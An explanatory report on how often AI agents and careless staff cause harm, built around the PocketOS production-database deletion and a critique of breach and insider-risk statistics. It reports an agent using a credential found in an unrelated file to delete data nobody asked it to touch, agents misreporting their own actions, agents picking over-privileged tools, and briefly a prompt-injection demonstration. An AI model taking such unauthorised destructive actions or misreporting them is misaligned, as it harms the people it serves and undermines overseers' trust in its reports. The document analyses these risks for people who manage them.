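# How large are the risks of error and careless misuse from autonomous AI agents? The evidence from incident data

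## What counts as a non-malicious harm from an AI agent, and how is its size measured?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line or a mailbox, and acts on the results. People use agents to write and run code, manage cloud servers, sort mail and send payments. Agents with this access can delete data, spend money or expose secrets even when nobody intends harm. Evidence on how often this happens and how much damage it does comes from security surveys about careless employees, public catalogues of AI failures, logs of agents at work, and controlled tests. Words such as "incident" have different meanings in these fields, so figures from different fields cannot be compared until those meanings are clear.

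### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms, which use it for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

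By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it carried authority over the whole Railway account. The agent used it to make a single call to a command named volumeDelete, which removed the production volume in nine seconds.

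Railway's API ran the command without asking for confirmation. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API did not, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project settings both contained rules against destructive commands, but these were only text in the model's input, and nothing enforced them. The backups were stored in the same volume as the data, so they appeared to have been deleted too.

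The two companies disagree about whether a Railway token's permissions can be narrowed. Crane complains that they can't. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, tied to one workspace or one project, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the token could do far more than its job required.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive got in touch on Sunday and the company restored everything within 30 minutes. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The company has since given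 API deletions the same 48-hour delay, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) attributes the change to this case.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Press reports quoted this "confession" at length. It is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds reported incidents offline, disregards agents' accounts of their own actions because agents had misreported them in several incidents.

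### Agent error, misuse and compromised credentials

An agent error is a harmful action that an agent takes while pursuing its task, with no attacker directing it. The deletion was an agent error. It was also an overeager action, which is one that goes beyond what the user authorised in order to complete the task.

Non-malicious misuse is careless or mistaken use of an agent by a person who intends no harm, such as granting it needless access. PocketOS had left a token where the agent could read it, and that token had full authority over PocketOS's account. Crane writes that he had no idea how much the token could do, so this was more a mistake than carelessness, but non-malicious misuse covers both.

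A compromised credential is a password, key or token that someone not entitled to it has obtained or used. The PocketOS case does not count as one, because no outsider took the token and the agent was working for the token's owner. It comes close, though, because a thief who got into the same files would have had the same power over the database as the agent did.

Commentators mostly blame people. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a security firm's commentary, attributes the core failure to human design choices, and an executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* calls it an access control failure. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses such losses for insurers, describes two layers of failure, first a token with too broad a scope and then an architecture that let one call reach both the data and the backups. These accounts don't rule out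 an error by the agent. The loss has no single cause, because the call would have failed with a narrower token, and the token would have sat unused in its file if the agent had not chosen to use it.

People who compile incident statistics tend to assign each event one main cause, so they need a rule for choosing it. When a report names several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision. An auditor of access rights would probably attribute the same event to excessive access. The share of incidents attributed to each cause therefore depends partly on who classifies them.

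The division is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A better model may make fewer errors, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a token he already holds. The frequency of agent errors also depends on more than the model. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 published incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between the points where a person is involved. They used public reports, which can show that the set-up matters but can hardly show how much.

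### Why theft appears in statistics on carelessness

The obvious source of comparison figures for humans is research on "insider risk", meaning harm that comes through the access of people an organisation trusts. But a fifth of the incidents in Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), the best-known survey of costs, are attacks by outsiders who steal employees' credentials.

The grouping is based on the employee's intent, not the attacker's, in all three of the following schemes. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency, classes an employee who opens an infected attachment in a phishing e-mail as an unintentional threat. MITRE's *Our Approach*, from an American research organisation, divides non-malicious insiders into the negligent, the mistaken and the "outsmarted", meaning people whom an adversary has fooled. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M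 USD Per Year* (2026), the sponsor's announcement of the Ponemon survey, puts credential theft under "outsmarted".

This is sensible for an employer deciding how to treat staff. MITRE worries that sending a fooled employee to remedial training, as if he had been negligent, will make him give up on vigilance. It works less well for estimating risk. Unlike the rate of mistyped addresses, the rate at which thieves get in depends on how many of them are trying and how good they are. A total that includes both can therefore rise because crime has risen, even if everybody is as careful as before.

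Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and the agent follows them, is hard to classify. By MITRE's reasoning, the agent is an outsmarted insider and so non-malicious. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 published records, reserves the class "safety failure" for events that no adversary triggered, which excludes prompt injection. Anyone comparing the "non-malicious" share of employee incidents with that of agent incidents therefore has to remove credential theft and trickery from the employee figure or add them to the agent figure. The term "non-malicious" is accurate for agent error and careless misuse, where no one involved means harm, but in cases of compromised credentials it describes only the person who lost them.

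### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event that harmed a real person or organisation. The PocketOS case qualifies. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI events, labels it an incident because the harm was real and not just potential. In a June 2025 case discussed by Kumar and colleagues, researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. No harm to any customer was documented, and the catalogue records the case as a demonstrated capability. Wang, Alam and colleagues also count such demonstrations as incidents, provided they work on a shipped product.

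A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by chance or because someone or something stopped it in time. If a safeguard had blocked the agent's call to Railway, the same choice would have been a near miss, and probably nobody outside PocketOS would have heard of it.

A hazard is a feature of the surroundings that makes an ordinary action harmful. In one of the replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues a test suite is connected to the live database, so that an agent which runs the tests to check its work, as any programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. At Railway the hazard was an API command that erased data at once, and it was there before the PocketOS agent came along. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee replies that deletion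 through the API is immediate and permanent. (The OECD monitor uses "hazard" in another sense, for an event whose harm stayed potential. That is nearer to a near miss.)

Severity is how bad a harmful event is, measured by money, data lost or how hard the harm is to reverse. It can change after the event. PocketOS had lost three months of reservations on Saturday, but by Sunday night the loss had shrunk to a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work. On 4 May, IANS still described significant gaps in the data. A catalogue based on the early reports would considerably overstate the severity of this case.

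### From a count to a risk

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, in sessions, actions, hours or organisation-years (one organisation observed for one year). The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. Together with severity they give the basic formula:

**expected yearly loss = exposure × harm rate × average severity**

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected number of incidents in a year, and multiplying that number by the third gives the expected loss. Suppose a firm runs 50,000 agent sessions a year, one session in 10,000 ends in harm, and the average harmful event costs $20,000. The firm should expect five incidents and a loss of $100,000 a year. The exposure and the rate have to use the same unit, and the average has to include only harmful events.

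A count of incidents supplies none of the three terms. Take two invented agents:

| | Sessions | Incidents | Harm rate | Average severity | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $500 | $5 |
| Agent B | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% | $50,000 | $10 |

Agent B has twice as many incidents as agent A, but A causes harm 50 times as often per session. B still causes more harm per session on average, because its rare failures are so much worse. Incident counts also depend on how much agents are used, so a catalogue's entries could double in a year while agents got safer, if people used them three times as much.

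The result of a comparison can also depend on the unit of exposure. Abdelwahab remarks that agents move faster than people and take more turns. If a person and an agent each make one harmful mistake per 100,000 actions, but the person performs 50 actions an hour and the agent 2,000, the person does harm once every 2,000 hours and the agent once every 50. Both measures are valid, though the agent's rate of harm is the same as the person's per action and 40 times as high per hour.

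Hazards bring in one more step. A test that places a hazard in the agent's path measures how often harm follows once the hazard is there, which is not yet the harm rate in ordinary work. If harm never occurs without the hazard, then

**harm rate = share of sessions that contain the hazard × harm rate in those sessions**

If one session in 2,000 at a workplace contains such a trap, and the agent falls into it one time in four, the agent causes harm in one session in 8,000. How often the trap occurs depends on how people have arranged their systems, so laboratory tests cannot measure it.

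Four kinds of evidence bear on these quantities. Statistics on people can measure how often careless acts and stolen credentials harm organisations in a year, and at what cost. Incident catalogues can show which harms have happened and how, but they can't give a rate without a count of deployments. Usage logs include the total number of sessions, so they can measure how often trouble arises in everyday work, as far as the log records it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, analyses 20,574 coding sessions. Controlled tests can measure how often an agent causes harm when a known hazard is present, and how often it does so in an otherwise identical setting without the hazard.

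## How often do carelessness and honest mistakes harm people and organisations?

Many of the often quoted figures about careless staff come from two annual studies. The American telecommunications company Verizon collects reports of security breaches and sorts them by how they happened. In its latest data, mistakes account for about one breach in thirteen. Ponemon Institute asks companies how many insider incidents they had and what they spent on them. In its latest data, the average company has more than one negligent incident a month. These figures can both be right, because the first is a share of breaches and the second is a count of incidents per company. Neither measures the chance that a given organisation will be harmed by a mistake this year.

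### Errors in Verizon's breach data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. The data come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers, police forces and national security agencies, as well as from Verizon's own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. All cases are coded the same way, by who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it. Verizon excludes cases with too little detail, but requires less detail for confirmed breaches.

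Verizon defines an "incident" as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, whether or not it harms anyone. A laptop left on a train can count even if no stranger ever opens it. A "breach" is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Of 525 cases of lost or stolen equipment, only 88 were confirmed breaches, perhaps because many owners couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data. The whole dataset contains 22,624 breaches.

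Verizon classifies 1,750 of these (7.7%) as "miscellaneous errors", although one passage in its report gives the share as "nearly 9%". In 61% of the error cases, somebody sent data to the wrong recipient, either by e-mail or through a mistake in a mass mailing. In 13%, somebody put a data store on the internet without proper access controls, and in 11%, somebody lost the item that held the data. Publishing errors, where private files end up on a public server, were only slightly less common.

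Of these breaches, 98% exposed personal data, so the harm, or at least the risk of it, fell partly on people outside the organisation. But Verizon counts each breach once, whether it affects one person or a million, and leaves out incidents that affect private individuals but no organisation. We therefore can't use its figures to estimate how often someone else's mistake harms a member of the public.

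Many errors come to light by luck, and those that nobody notices are never recorded as cases. Publishing errors typically surface when search engines index the files and customers look up their own names. Outside security researchers find most of the unprotected data stores, and Verizon admits that it doesn't know how often less well-intentioned people have also found them and copied the data without telling anyone.

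Developers, system administrators and ordinary users are most often responsible for these mistakes. There are far more ordinary users, but developers and administrators usually have access to more data and more control over it, so the same mistake can do more damage.

### Why the share of errors fell from 25% to 8%

Errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. It would be wrong to conclude that staff have become three times as careful. Verizon has got better at collecting cases in bulk from ransomware gangs and from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and each of those cases enlarges the total of which errors are a share. The number of error breaches has probably gone up. A chart from the 2025 edition, which the security company DomainTools reproduces, has errors in 14% of 10,798 breaches, or about 1,500, against 1,750 a year later. (The 14% includes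 breaches in which an error was only one of several steps, so the true increase may be larger.)

The regional figures depend just as much on who sends in cases. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, errors account for 14% of breaches, down from 19% the year before. The region has 27% of all breaches but nearly half of the world's error cases, about 850. In Asia and the Pacific, insiders, whether careless or malicious, account for 1% of breaches. Among organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, Verizon attributes 100% of 7,152 breaches to outsiders, which isn't credible because it would mean that practically nobody at a small firm exposed data by mistake all year.

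Reporting rules probably explain a good part of the pattern. British organisations must tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty covers misdirected e-mails and lost folders as well as hacks. The regulator also contributes data to Verizon. Elsewhere, more of the cases may come from forensic firms that victims hire after an attack, and few companies hire such firms over a misaddressed letter.

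Regulators' files are a better source on small human mistakes than criminals' claims or forensic case notes, but they don't yield a rate either. A mistake appears in them only if the organisation notices it, judges it serious enough to report and obeys the law. Notifications can rise because staff leaked more data or because employers reported more of the leaks.

Comparisons between industries need the same caution. Insiders cause 22% of breaches in education and 19% in health care, but 5% in manufacturing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity* presents health care as one of the sectors that staff mistakes affect most, and errors have been among the leading causes of its breaches for as long as Verizon has kept track. Hospital staff may make more mistakes with data because they handle so much of it. But hospitals also have strict reporting rules, and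 Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) warns that differences in these rules affect how each industry looks.

Verizon's data include almost no accidental deletions. Although its definition of an incident covers them, 1,750 of its 1,757 error incidents were leaks. When a technician wipes a database, as the agent did at PocketOS, no data leaks, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data rarely hear of it. Accidental outages are also poorly covered. Verizon notes that many of the year's newsworthy outages were accidents, but its chapter on loss of service analyses attacks. The 8% is in effect a figure for leaks, and it can't be compared with how often agents delete things.

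### Why 62% is not an error rate

The best-known figure in Verizon's report is that 62% of breaches involved the "human element", up from 60%, a change Verizon considers too small to analyse. The term covers any breach in which a person played an unintentional part, and in most of these an attacker did the harm, so 62% is not the share of breaches that people cause by being careless.

DomainTools reproduces a chart that breaks down the previous edition's 60% figure. Abuse of credentials figured in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and a person's interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than 60%, because one breach can fall into several categories. For example, someone gives away a password in reply to a phishing e-mail, and the thief then logs in with it.

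In 2026 errors account for roughly an eighth of the human element. The pattern is even clearer at small firms, where Verizon finds a human element in 45% of breaches and an outside attacker in practically all of them. The employees involved were mostly "outsmarted", in MITRE's word. Some were not even outsmarted, because thieves also use passwords taken from earlier breaches, possibly at another company, so the account's owner may have done nothing careless at the victim firm.

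The 62% also leaves out some carelessness. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* explains that Verizon has excluded what it calls privilege misuse since the 2024 edition, because malicious insiders need different treatment from people who make mistakes. But by 2026 most privilege misuse was not malicious. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of these breaches, and its example is an employee who e-mails company files to a private account to work from home. This is careless misuse, because the employee knowingly breaks the rules but means no harm. If the 60% holds for all 766 breaches in the category, about 460 were careless misuse. Adding these to the errors brings non-malicious acts by insiders to about a tenth of all breaches.

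Even if the category were perfectly drawn, a share of breaches would not measure how often breaches happen, because the data leave out organisations that had none. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against treating such shares as probabilities. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the case reaches a contributor with enough detail.

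Suppose a sector of 10,000 firms has 100 breaches in a year, eight of them caused by errors. The error share is 8%, and the error rate is eight per 10,000 firm-years, or 0.08%. If ransomware attacks stopped and the total fell to 20 breaches, including the same eight errors, the error share would rise to 40%, although the error rate and employees' behaviour had not changed.

### Negligent incidents per company

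Ponemon Institute's survey comes closer to measuring a rate, because it counts incidents per organisation per year. Its interviewers spoke to 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. According to DTEX, which paid for the study and sells software for monitoring insiders, the fieldwork took two months and ended in September 2025.

The average organisation reported 13.8 incidents a year from negligent or mistaken employees, at a cost of $747,107 each, or $10.3 million in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* gives ignoring warnings from the IT department as an example of negligence, and pressing the wrong button as an example of a mistake. There are no separate figures for the two, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the total is due to honest error.

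Ponemon defines an incident as anything that diminishes an organisation's "core data, networks or enterprise systems", which could include accidental deletions as well as leaks. Ponemon's results also depend heavily on what the interviewees regard as negligence. Its examples of careless behaviour include forgetting to install security updates, so if criminals break in through an unpatched server, a company's security staff may report a negligent insider, while Verizon would record an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. Such cases probably explain part of the gap between the two studies.

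The choice of organisations matters more, because all 354 had at least one "material event caused by an insider". The average of 13.8 therefore covers only organisations that had incidents. If half of all comparable companies had no incidents in the year, the average across all of them would be about seven, and if nine in ten had none, it would be 1.4. Ponemon doesn't estimate how many companies had no such event, so its average can't be converted into a rate for companies in general.

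The totals also don't match. Ponemon says it analysed 7,490 incidents, or 21.2 for each of the 354 organisations. But DTEX gives an average of 25.4, which is the sum of the averages for negligence (13.8), malice (6.3) and credential theft (5.3). That average would mean nearly 9,000 incidents in total. Neither Ponemon's summary nor DTEX's announcement explains the difference of about 1,500.

Such a gap could arise from the common practice of averaging each type of incident only over the companies that had it. Suppose one company has ten negligent incidents, and another has ten negligent incidents and four thefts. The true average is 12 incidents per company, but this method gives ten plus four, or 14. Alternatively, the 7,490 may be only the incidents that Ponemon examined closely. The published percentages also suggest two different bases, since Ponemon puts malicious insiders at 27% of incidents,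 whereas 6.3 out of 25.4 is 25%.

The choice of count affects the headline cost. DTEX's total of $19.5 million a year comes from multiplying the average number of each type of incident by its cost per incident, so it depends on the higher count of 13.8 negligent incidents per organisation. If negligence caused 53% of 7,490 incidents, as in Ponemon's summary, the average organisation had 11.2 negligent incidents and, at the same cost per incident, spent $8.4 million on them. The published numbers support only a range of 11 to 14 negligent incidents a year.

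Whether insider incidents are becoming more frequent depends on the measure. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) concludes that organisations are making no progress against them, because 68% had 21 or more in the year, up from 57%. But the average number of incidents per organisation fell by about 6% from the previous edition, *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (Ponemon Institute, 2025), which reported 7,868 incidents at 349 organisations, or 22.5 each.

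The costs are harder to believe than the counts. Organisations with fewer than 500 employees supposedly spend $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, which is more than $17,800 per employee. The figure is this high partly because Ponemon includes monitoring and security software in the cost of incidents, and technology makes up 30% of the total. The $747,107 therefore includes some of what companies pay to look for mistakes, so it doesn't measure the damage that a typical mistake does. DTEX, the survey's sponsor, sells products for finding such mistakes and has reason to prefer large numbers. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a second survey with a different sponsor would be more useful than another edition of this one.

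### Human error in IBM's study

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives each breach a single cause. Malicious attacks account for 51%, human error for 26% and IT failures for 23%. Unlike Verizon's categories, these don't overlap, so a breach that began with an employee's mistake and ended in theft is counted as either human error or an attack. IBM's share for human error is about three times Verizon's.

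The two figures used to be closer. In the edition two years before its latest, Verizon found errors in 28% of breaches, according to SANS Institute. That share then fell sharply as many more ransomware cases entered Verizon's data. IBM's researchers ask breached organisations what happened, so their results don't give extra weight to breaches that criminals advertise. IBM's approach may therefore be more useful to a company that wants to know what sort of breach it is likely to have. But it can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is, because it covers only organisations that have had one.

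It also isn't a fully independent check on the insider survey, because Ponemon Institute collects the data for both. The split is no longer new, and the headline findings of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) cover the cost of breaches and a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks, which have little to do with honest mistakes.

### Staff who give company data to AI tools

A newer form of carelessness is pasting confidential material into a chatbot. Verizon reports that 45% of employees now use AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. These figures include use that the employer has authorised, so they don't show that unapproved use has tripled, although they appear in a passage about "shadow AI", the use of AI services outside the employer's control.

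Account type is a better indicator of unapproved use. Of those who use AI on work devices, 67% use non-company accounts, down from 72%. If both percentages describe the same population, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through a private account, up from 11% a year before, because there are three times as many AI users. Using a private account doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, let alone that confidential data went through it. Verizon also found that at the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect what the user is looking at, so data can leave the company without anyone pasting it into an AI tool.

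To measure what people send, Verizon uses data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive material leaving a company. Shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in these records, and its share has grown fourfold in a year. One of Verizon's charts covers 4.28 million flagged events from non-malicious insiders, and another covers about 858,000 that involved AI tools. If the second set is part of the first, about a fifth of the flagged non-malicious events involved AI tools.

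Source code was the most common material, far more common than images or structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents made up 3.2%, which would be about 27,000 events. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* also lists legal papers, architecture diagrams and strategic plans. It describes AI meeting assistants whose transcripts preserve confidential discussions.

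The software flags breaches of policy, not actual harm, and a breach may have no consequences. When a developer pastes source code into a chatbot, the code leaves the company's control, but that doesn't mean a competitor can read it. The harm depends on what the provider keeps, who can see it and whether anyone breaks in, and none of that is in the records. The number of flagged events also depends on how many companies install the software and how strictly they configure it. It would be reasonable to treat these events as near misses with an unknown chance of leading to harm.

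The average number of policy violations per employee would be misleading. Verizon's contributors have said for years that a small group of people commits a large part of all violations. A firm with 1,000 employees and 1,000 violations averages one per employee, even if 20 people commit nearly all of them.

Infosecurity Magazine describes the insider survey's losses from negligence as "driven by shadow AI". In the survey, 73% of organisations worry that unauthorised AI use is a hidden route for data to leave, but this figure measures concern rather than incidents. The $10.3 million in losses covers negligence of every kind, and no published figure shows how much of it is due to AI.

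The survey's figures for human insiders may include some harm caused by AI agents. DTEX reports that only 19% of the organisations classify agents as equivalent to human insiders, and that nearly half have little or no visibility into what their agents do. When an agent deletes something it shouldn't, one company may record it as employee negligence, another may record a software fault, and a third may record nothing. Agents probably caused only a small part of the harm in the human figures, since 19% of organisations used them in daily work in 2025.

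### Which of these figures are rates

None of these sources shows how often carelessness harms organisations in general, because their counts of harm leave out organisations where nothing went wrong. Ponemon's average applies only to organisations that had already had a material insider event, and the count behind it is in some doubt. Verizon's figure for AI use does give a proportion of employees, but it measures a habit rather than harm.

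| Source | Unit | Population | Definition | Figure | True rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, human element | Share of breaches | Breaches known to contributors, Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Any unintentional human part, including stolen credentials and phishing | 62% | No |
| Verizon, errors | Share of breaches | The same | Mistakes by insiders, nearly all of them leaks | 8% worldwide; 14% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | No |
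| Ponemon Institute, negligence | Incidents per organisation per year | 354 organisations with at least one material insider event | Careless or mistaken acts that diminish core data, networks or systems | 13.8, or about 11 from the total count | Only for organisations already affected |
| IBM, human error | Share of breaches | Breached organisations, 2025 edition | Human error as the single cause | 26% | No |
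| Verizon, AI use | Share of employees | Employees using corporate devices | AI use at least once every 15 days, authorised or not | 45% | Yes, of use but not of harm |
| Verizon, data sent to AI tools | Share of flagged events | About 858,000 events at companies with monitoring software | Research and technical documents sent to untrusted AI tools | 3.2% | No |

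## How often do compromised credentials cause harm, and how much access do agents hold?

One survey suggests that an organisation has about a 10% chance of being harmed by an attack on its accounts in a given year. Published figures for how often compromised credentials cause harm range from 13% to 71%, but they measure other things. The 13% is the share of breaches that began with somebody abusing a credential. The 71%, from the same survey as the 10% estimate, is the share of organisations that noticed at least one attack on their accounts in a year, including attacks that did no damage.

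### Stolen credentials in breach data

The 13% comes from Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026). A year earlier the figure was 22%, and credential abuse was still the most common way in. Part of the fall comes from a change of categories. Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to get an employee's help, and some cases involve both pretexting and credential abuse. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%. The number of breaches that began with credentials probably rose even though their share fell. It was about 3,200 by the old method, and the previous year's dataset was half the size.

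Verizon's other figure, 39%, covers breaches that involved credential abuse at any point. If an attacker gets in through an unpatched server and then uses an administrator's password to reach the customer database, the breach counts toward the 39% but not the 13%. The 39% is more useful for deciding how much access to give a password or token, because it includes the cases where a credential let an intruder go further.

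Both percentages exclude breaches that Verizon classes as errors or misuse. People who repeat the numbers tend to omit this exclusion. For example, the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports the figure as 39% of breaches. If no error or misuse case involved a stolen credential, the figures would be about 34% and 11% of all 22,624 breaches.

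Credential leaks are much more common than breaches. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports that 73% of the ransomware victims Verizon checked had a credential leak or a password-stealing malware infection in the year before the attack. Small organisations in that dataset had a median of seven leaks a year, and larger ones had a median of 20. The 73% doesn't show that the leaks led to the attacks, because there is no matching figure for organisations that escaped ransomware. Leaks are so frequent that many of those organisations may have had one too.

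### How often identity attacks do damage

Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) comes closer to a rate, because it includes organisations that reported no breach. Sophos, which sells protection against such attacks, commissioned interviews in early 2026 with 5,000 IT and security managers at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries. Of the organisations, 70.9% reported at least one "identity-related security breach" in the past year, with an average of 3.1 among those affected.

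But 85.4% of the affected organisations stopped their most serious attack before it did any damage, so many of the events Sophos calls breaches were near misses. Only 510 organisations, or 10.2% of the 5,000, failed to stop the attack. This is an annual rate of harm, although it depends on what managers noticed and chose to call a breach. Another 6.4% said they might have had a breach without knowing it. The rate of reported breaches was 88.7% in Switzerland and 62.6% in Germany, and this gap may reflect differences in how people understood the question as much as differences in how often thieves attacked.

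Sophos also misstates one of its headline findings. It says the smallest organisations were "72% less likely to detect" an attack than those with 1,001 to 3,000 employees. The 72% is actually how much more likely they were to fail, since 19.4% of the smallest organisations failed to stop their worst attack, compared with 11.3% of the larger ones. Their success rates were much closer, at about 81% and 89%.

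Sophos reports causes only for the 510 organisations that suffered damage, and respondents could choose several. "Human error" was the most common cause, at 42.7%, but the full wording of this option is "employee tricked into providing credentials", so it leaves out ordinary carelessness, such as keeping a password in a shared document. More than a quarter of the 510 blamed an employee who had deliberately helped the attacker.

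Weak management of non-human identities comes next, with 40.6% (207 organisations, or about 4% of everyone surveyed). A non-human identity is an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. Sophos's examples of weak management are keys stored in code, credentials that never change, and accounts left over from applications no longer in use. The 40.6% is probably the closest published figure to the risk that agents' credentials add, since agents rely on the same kinds of keys and accounts, but Sophos doesn't report how many of the 207 cases involved an agent.

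Ponemon Institute's average number of credential thefts per organisation rose from 4.8 to 5.3 a year, although the total count of incidents again supports a lower figure, 4.2. The average in Sophos's survey is about 2.2 attacks per organisation, including organisations that had none. Ponemon's higher number is to be expected, since its sample leaves out unaffected organisations and includes some with more than 75,000 staff.

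| Figure | Source | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Verizon | Breaches that began with credential abuse | 19,905 breaches, excluding errors and misuse |
| 39% | Verizon | Breaches with credential abuse at any point | The same |
| 71% | Sophos | Organisations with at least one identity attack in a year, stopped or not | 5,000 organisations |
| 10% | Calculated from Sophos | Organisations whose worst identity attack did damage | The same |
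| 4.2 to 5.3 a year | Ponemon Institute | Credential thefts per organisation | 354 organisations with a material insider event |

All of these figures concern organisations, so they can't be used to estimate how often thieves take over a private person's e-mail or bank account.

### How agents add to the exposure

An agent needs a credential to read a mailbox or change a server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they can choose how to do a task, and that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. A developer who doesn't know which services the agent will need can avoid interruptions by connecting all of them.

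These credentials often end up in plain text. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to SecurityBrief, the documentation for MCP servers often recommends writing credentials directly into a configuration file. The security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in the MCP configuration files it studied. ("Secret" is the usual term for a password, key or token that gives access to a system.)

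Leaked credentials often keep working for years. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. In Sophos's survey, 34% of organisations rotated or audited their non-human identities at least weekly, compared with 24% of the 207 whose damaging attack involved weak management of such identities.

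An agent that runs under a person's account inherits that person's permissions, and most accounts have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which 99.8% had excessive permissions. Verizon found that organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their suppliers' cloud systems.

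Unneeded permissions stay in place because the people who hold them rarely use them. An accountant whose login could delete the customer database will probably never find out that it can. An agent using the same login may try commands the accountant has never heard of, so a permission that was harmless for years can become dangerous without anyone changing it.

There is some evidence that agents use more privilege than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a more limited one would have sufficed. *SkillScope* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend what an agent can do. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took actions that exceeded the privileges their task required. This share counts all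 published skills equally, regardless of how often people run them, so a few popular skills could make the risk in practice much higher or lower.

### Secrets that agents read and pass on

Coding agents read many files to understand a project, and some contain credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills whose instructions contain credentials, and scripts that print a key to the screen, where it becomes part of the text the model is working with. The agent may then copy the key into a log, a message or a new file. Existing detection software was built to find keys in program code and doesn't check for leaks like these, so counts of leaked credentials leave them out.

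The best available measurements concern public code. GitGuardian, which scans commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, found that 3.2% of the public commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

The comparison doesn't show that the agent doubles the risk, because people who use coding agents may be less experienced or may build more programs that need keys. Their commits may also be larger, in which case the rate of leaks per line could be the same with or without an agent. GitGuardian itself stresses that people still play a critical role, since developers can check a commit before publishing it. Whatever the cause, 32 leaks per 1,000 commits is a high rate.

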